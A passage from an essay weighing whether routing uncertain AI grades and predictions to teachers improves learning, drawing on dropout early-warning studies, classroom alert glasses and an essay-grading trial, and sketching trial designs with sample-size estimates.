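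Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to act on a warning, although the state offered training and online materials. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the state did not prescribe how schools should respond to a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. A high-risk label might have led to tutoring in one school and a phone call in another.

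The individual scores may also have added little to what schools could already know. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have chosen an equally suitable group of students from facts about their schools and districts alone. They think the main obstacle was poor access to well-resourced schools and neighbourhoods, which better predictions don't improve.

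Ranking students by score could have sent help to the wrong students first. Among students with a true graduation rate of 80%, the system predicted about a 35% chance of graduating for White students and about 60% for other students. White students would therefore have come earlier in a queue than equally at-risk classmates. The study doesn't establish whether this widened the gap in results.

Other early-warning systems have had modest effects. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 73 schools that found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure.

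### Why one alert seems to have helped more

The glasses directed a teacher who was already in the room to a student who was stuck at that moment. The teacher could see the student's recent errors and often needed only to ask a question to help the student continue. In Wisconsin, a counsellor received a score about an event four years away, and the score did not identify a specific problem to solve. Acting on it required extra tutoring, counselling or money, which did not come with the warning.

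Teachers also learned something new from the glasses. One said that without them she "wouldn't have known this student was doing this at this time." By contrast, a counsellor in a school where many students drop out would learn little from software that tells her that her students are at risk.

The two studies' results differ partly because raising a score on equations after two lessons on equations is much easier than changing whether someone graduates. The studies can't prove that timing or a clear next step made the difference, but they suggest that a deferred case should contain a current problem, the work that shows it and something the teacher can do about it today. "Maya chose 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 twice this morning" meets that description, while "Maya: prediction uncertain" is closer to a Wisconsin risk label.

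A student can need help without being hard to predict. The glasses flagged students who were making no progress. A student who reliably fails every fractions question is easy to predict, so a routing system would not send that student's case to the teacher.

### What else the teacher could do with the time

Suppose a teacher has time to review 20 deferred grades, and 8 of them are wrong. With a better confidence measure, the teacher might find 10 errors in the same number of reviews. Ten more reviews would find three or four more errors, even if only 35% of those grades were wrong. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) makes a similar argument about programmes that look for people in need. In its mathematical model, reaching more people does more good than improving the predictions, except when the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the differences in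 outcomes. By analogy, a school that already has a fairly good AI grader might gain more from an extra hour of a teaching assistant's time than from a better measure of uncertainty.

Time teachers spend reviewing grades is time they can't spend helping students directly. Twenty one-minute reviews take as long as 50 visits to students of 24 seconds each. If two of the reviews change what a student does next, the visits are a better use of time if more than two of them help a student by the same amount. Nobody has measured these rates for routing, but more than two helpful visits out of 50 is not a demanding standard.

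Routing compares more favorably when the teacher reviews grades in the evening, because the review doesn't take time from visiting students. She gives up planning, rest or other work instead, and the loss to students is harder to see.

### The case for a benefit and the case for none

Supporters of routing can point to the glasses, which show that software can improve learning by directing small amounts of a teacher's attention. They can also argue that the Brazilian graders added nothing because they were strangers who answered every student three days late. A routed system would give most students instant feedback and send the remaining cases to someone who knows the student.

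The teacher may also learn from deferred answers what students misunderstand. If she sees in the queue that ten students think cold flows from the spoon into the hand, spending five minutes on this at the start of the next lesson could help all ten. That would help far more than correcting their grades one at a time, and the earlier estimate of 0.02 standard deviations would be much too low. This benefit depends on the teacher seeing the answers before that lesson, preferably grouped by question.

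A sceptic can reply that students in the Brazilian trial who received a human grade for every essay liked the comments better but wrote no better in the exam. Routing would give students human feedback on only some of their work. The gain from the glasses came from finding students who were stuck, which a school could do by counting failed attempts, without measuring uncertainty.

Many errors also disappear as the student keeps working. When a knowledge-tracing model underestimates a student and gives her an easy question, she gets it right and the estimate rises. After a few more questions, the estimate may be accurate again before the teacher has opened the queue. In that case, the review takes up the teacher's time without changing anything.

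Routing seems less likely to improve learning when a prediction only chooses a student's next question, because a mistake lasts a minute or two. It has a better chance of helping when a wrong prediction would affect a student's work for days or weeks, for example by having them skip a unit or move to a lower group, and a teacher can act before the decision takes effect. Even then, the benefit is a reasonable guess based on related studies.

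### A trial of routing itself

A full trial would randomly assign classes to four arrangements: no review, review of the least certain cases, review of the same number of random cases, and the same amount of teacher time spent helping students directly. Comparing the two kinds of review would show whether uncertainty is worth measuring, and comparing review with direct help would show which is the better use of teachers' time. The LearnLM researchers recommend following students for several months and using outside tests, which would make sense here too.

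Such a trial might have to be very large. The Brazilian experiment detected a gain of about 0.1 standard deviations with 19,000 students. Detecting a gain of 0.02 standard deviations with the same reliability would take about 25 times as many students, or 475,000.

A smaller experiment could test the fourth link using only cases where the teacher and the AI would choose different practice activities. The software would follow the teacher's choice in a random half of these cases and the AI's in the other half, then give both groups the same short test. If the teacher's choice raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, about 350 disagreements would usually be enough to detect it. At two disagreements per class per assignment, 18 classes could supply them in ten assignments. Randomizing would be acceptable for low-stakes practice, where nobody yet knows which choice is better, but not for grades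 that a teacher has already found to be wrong.
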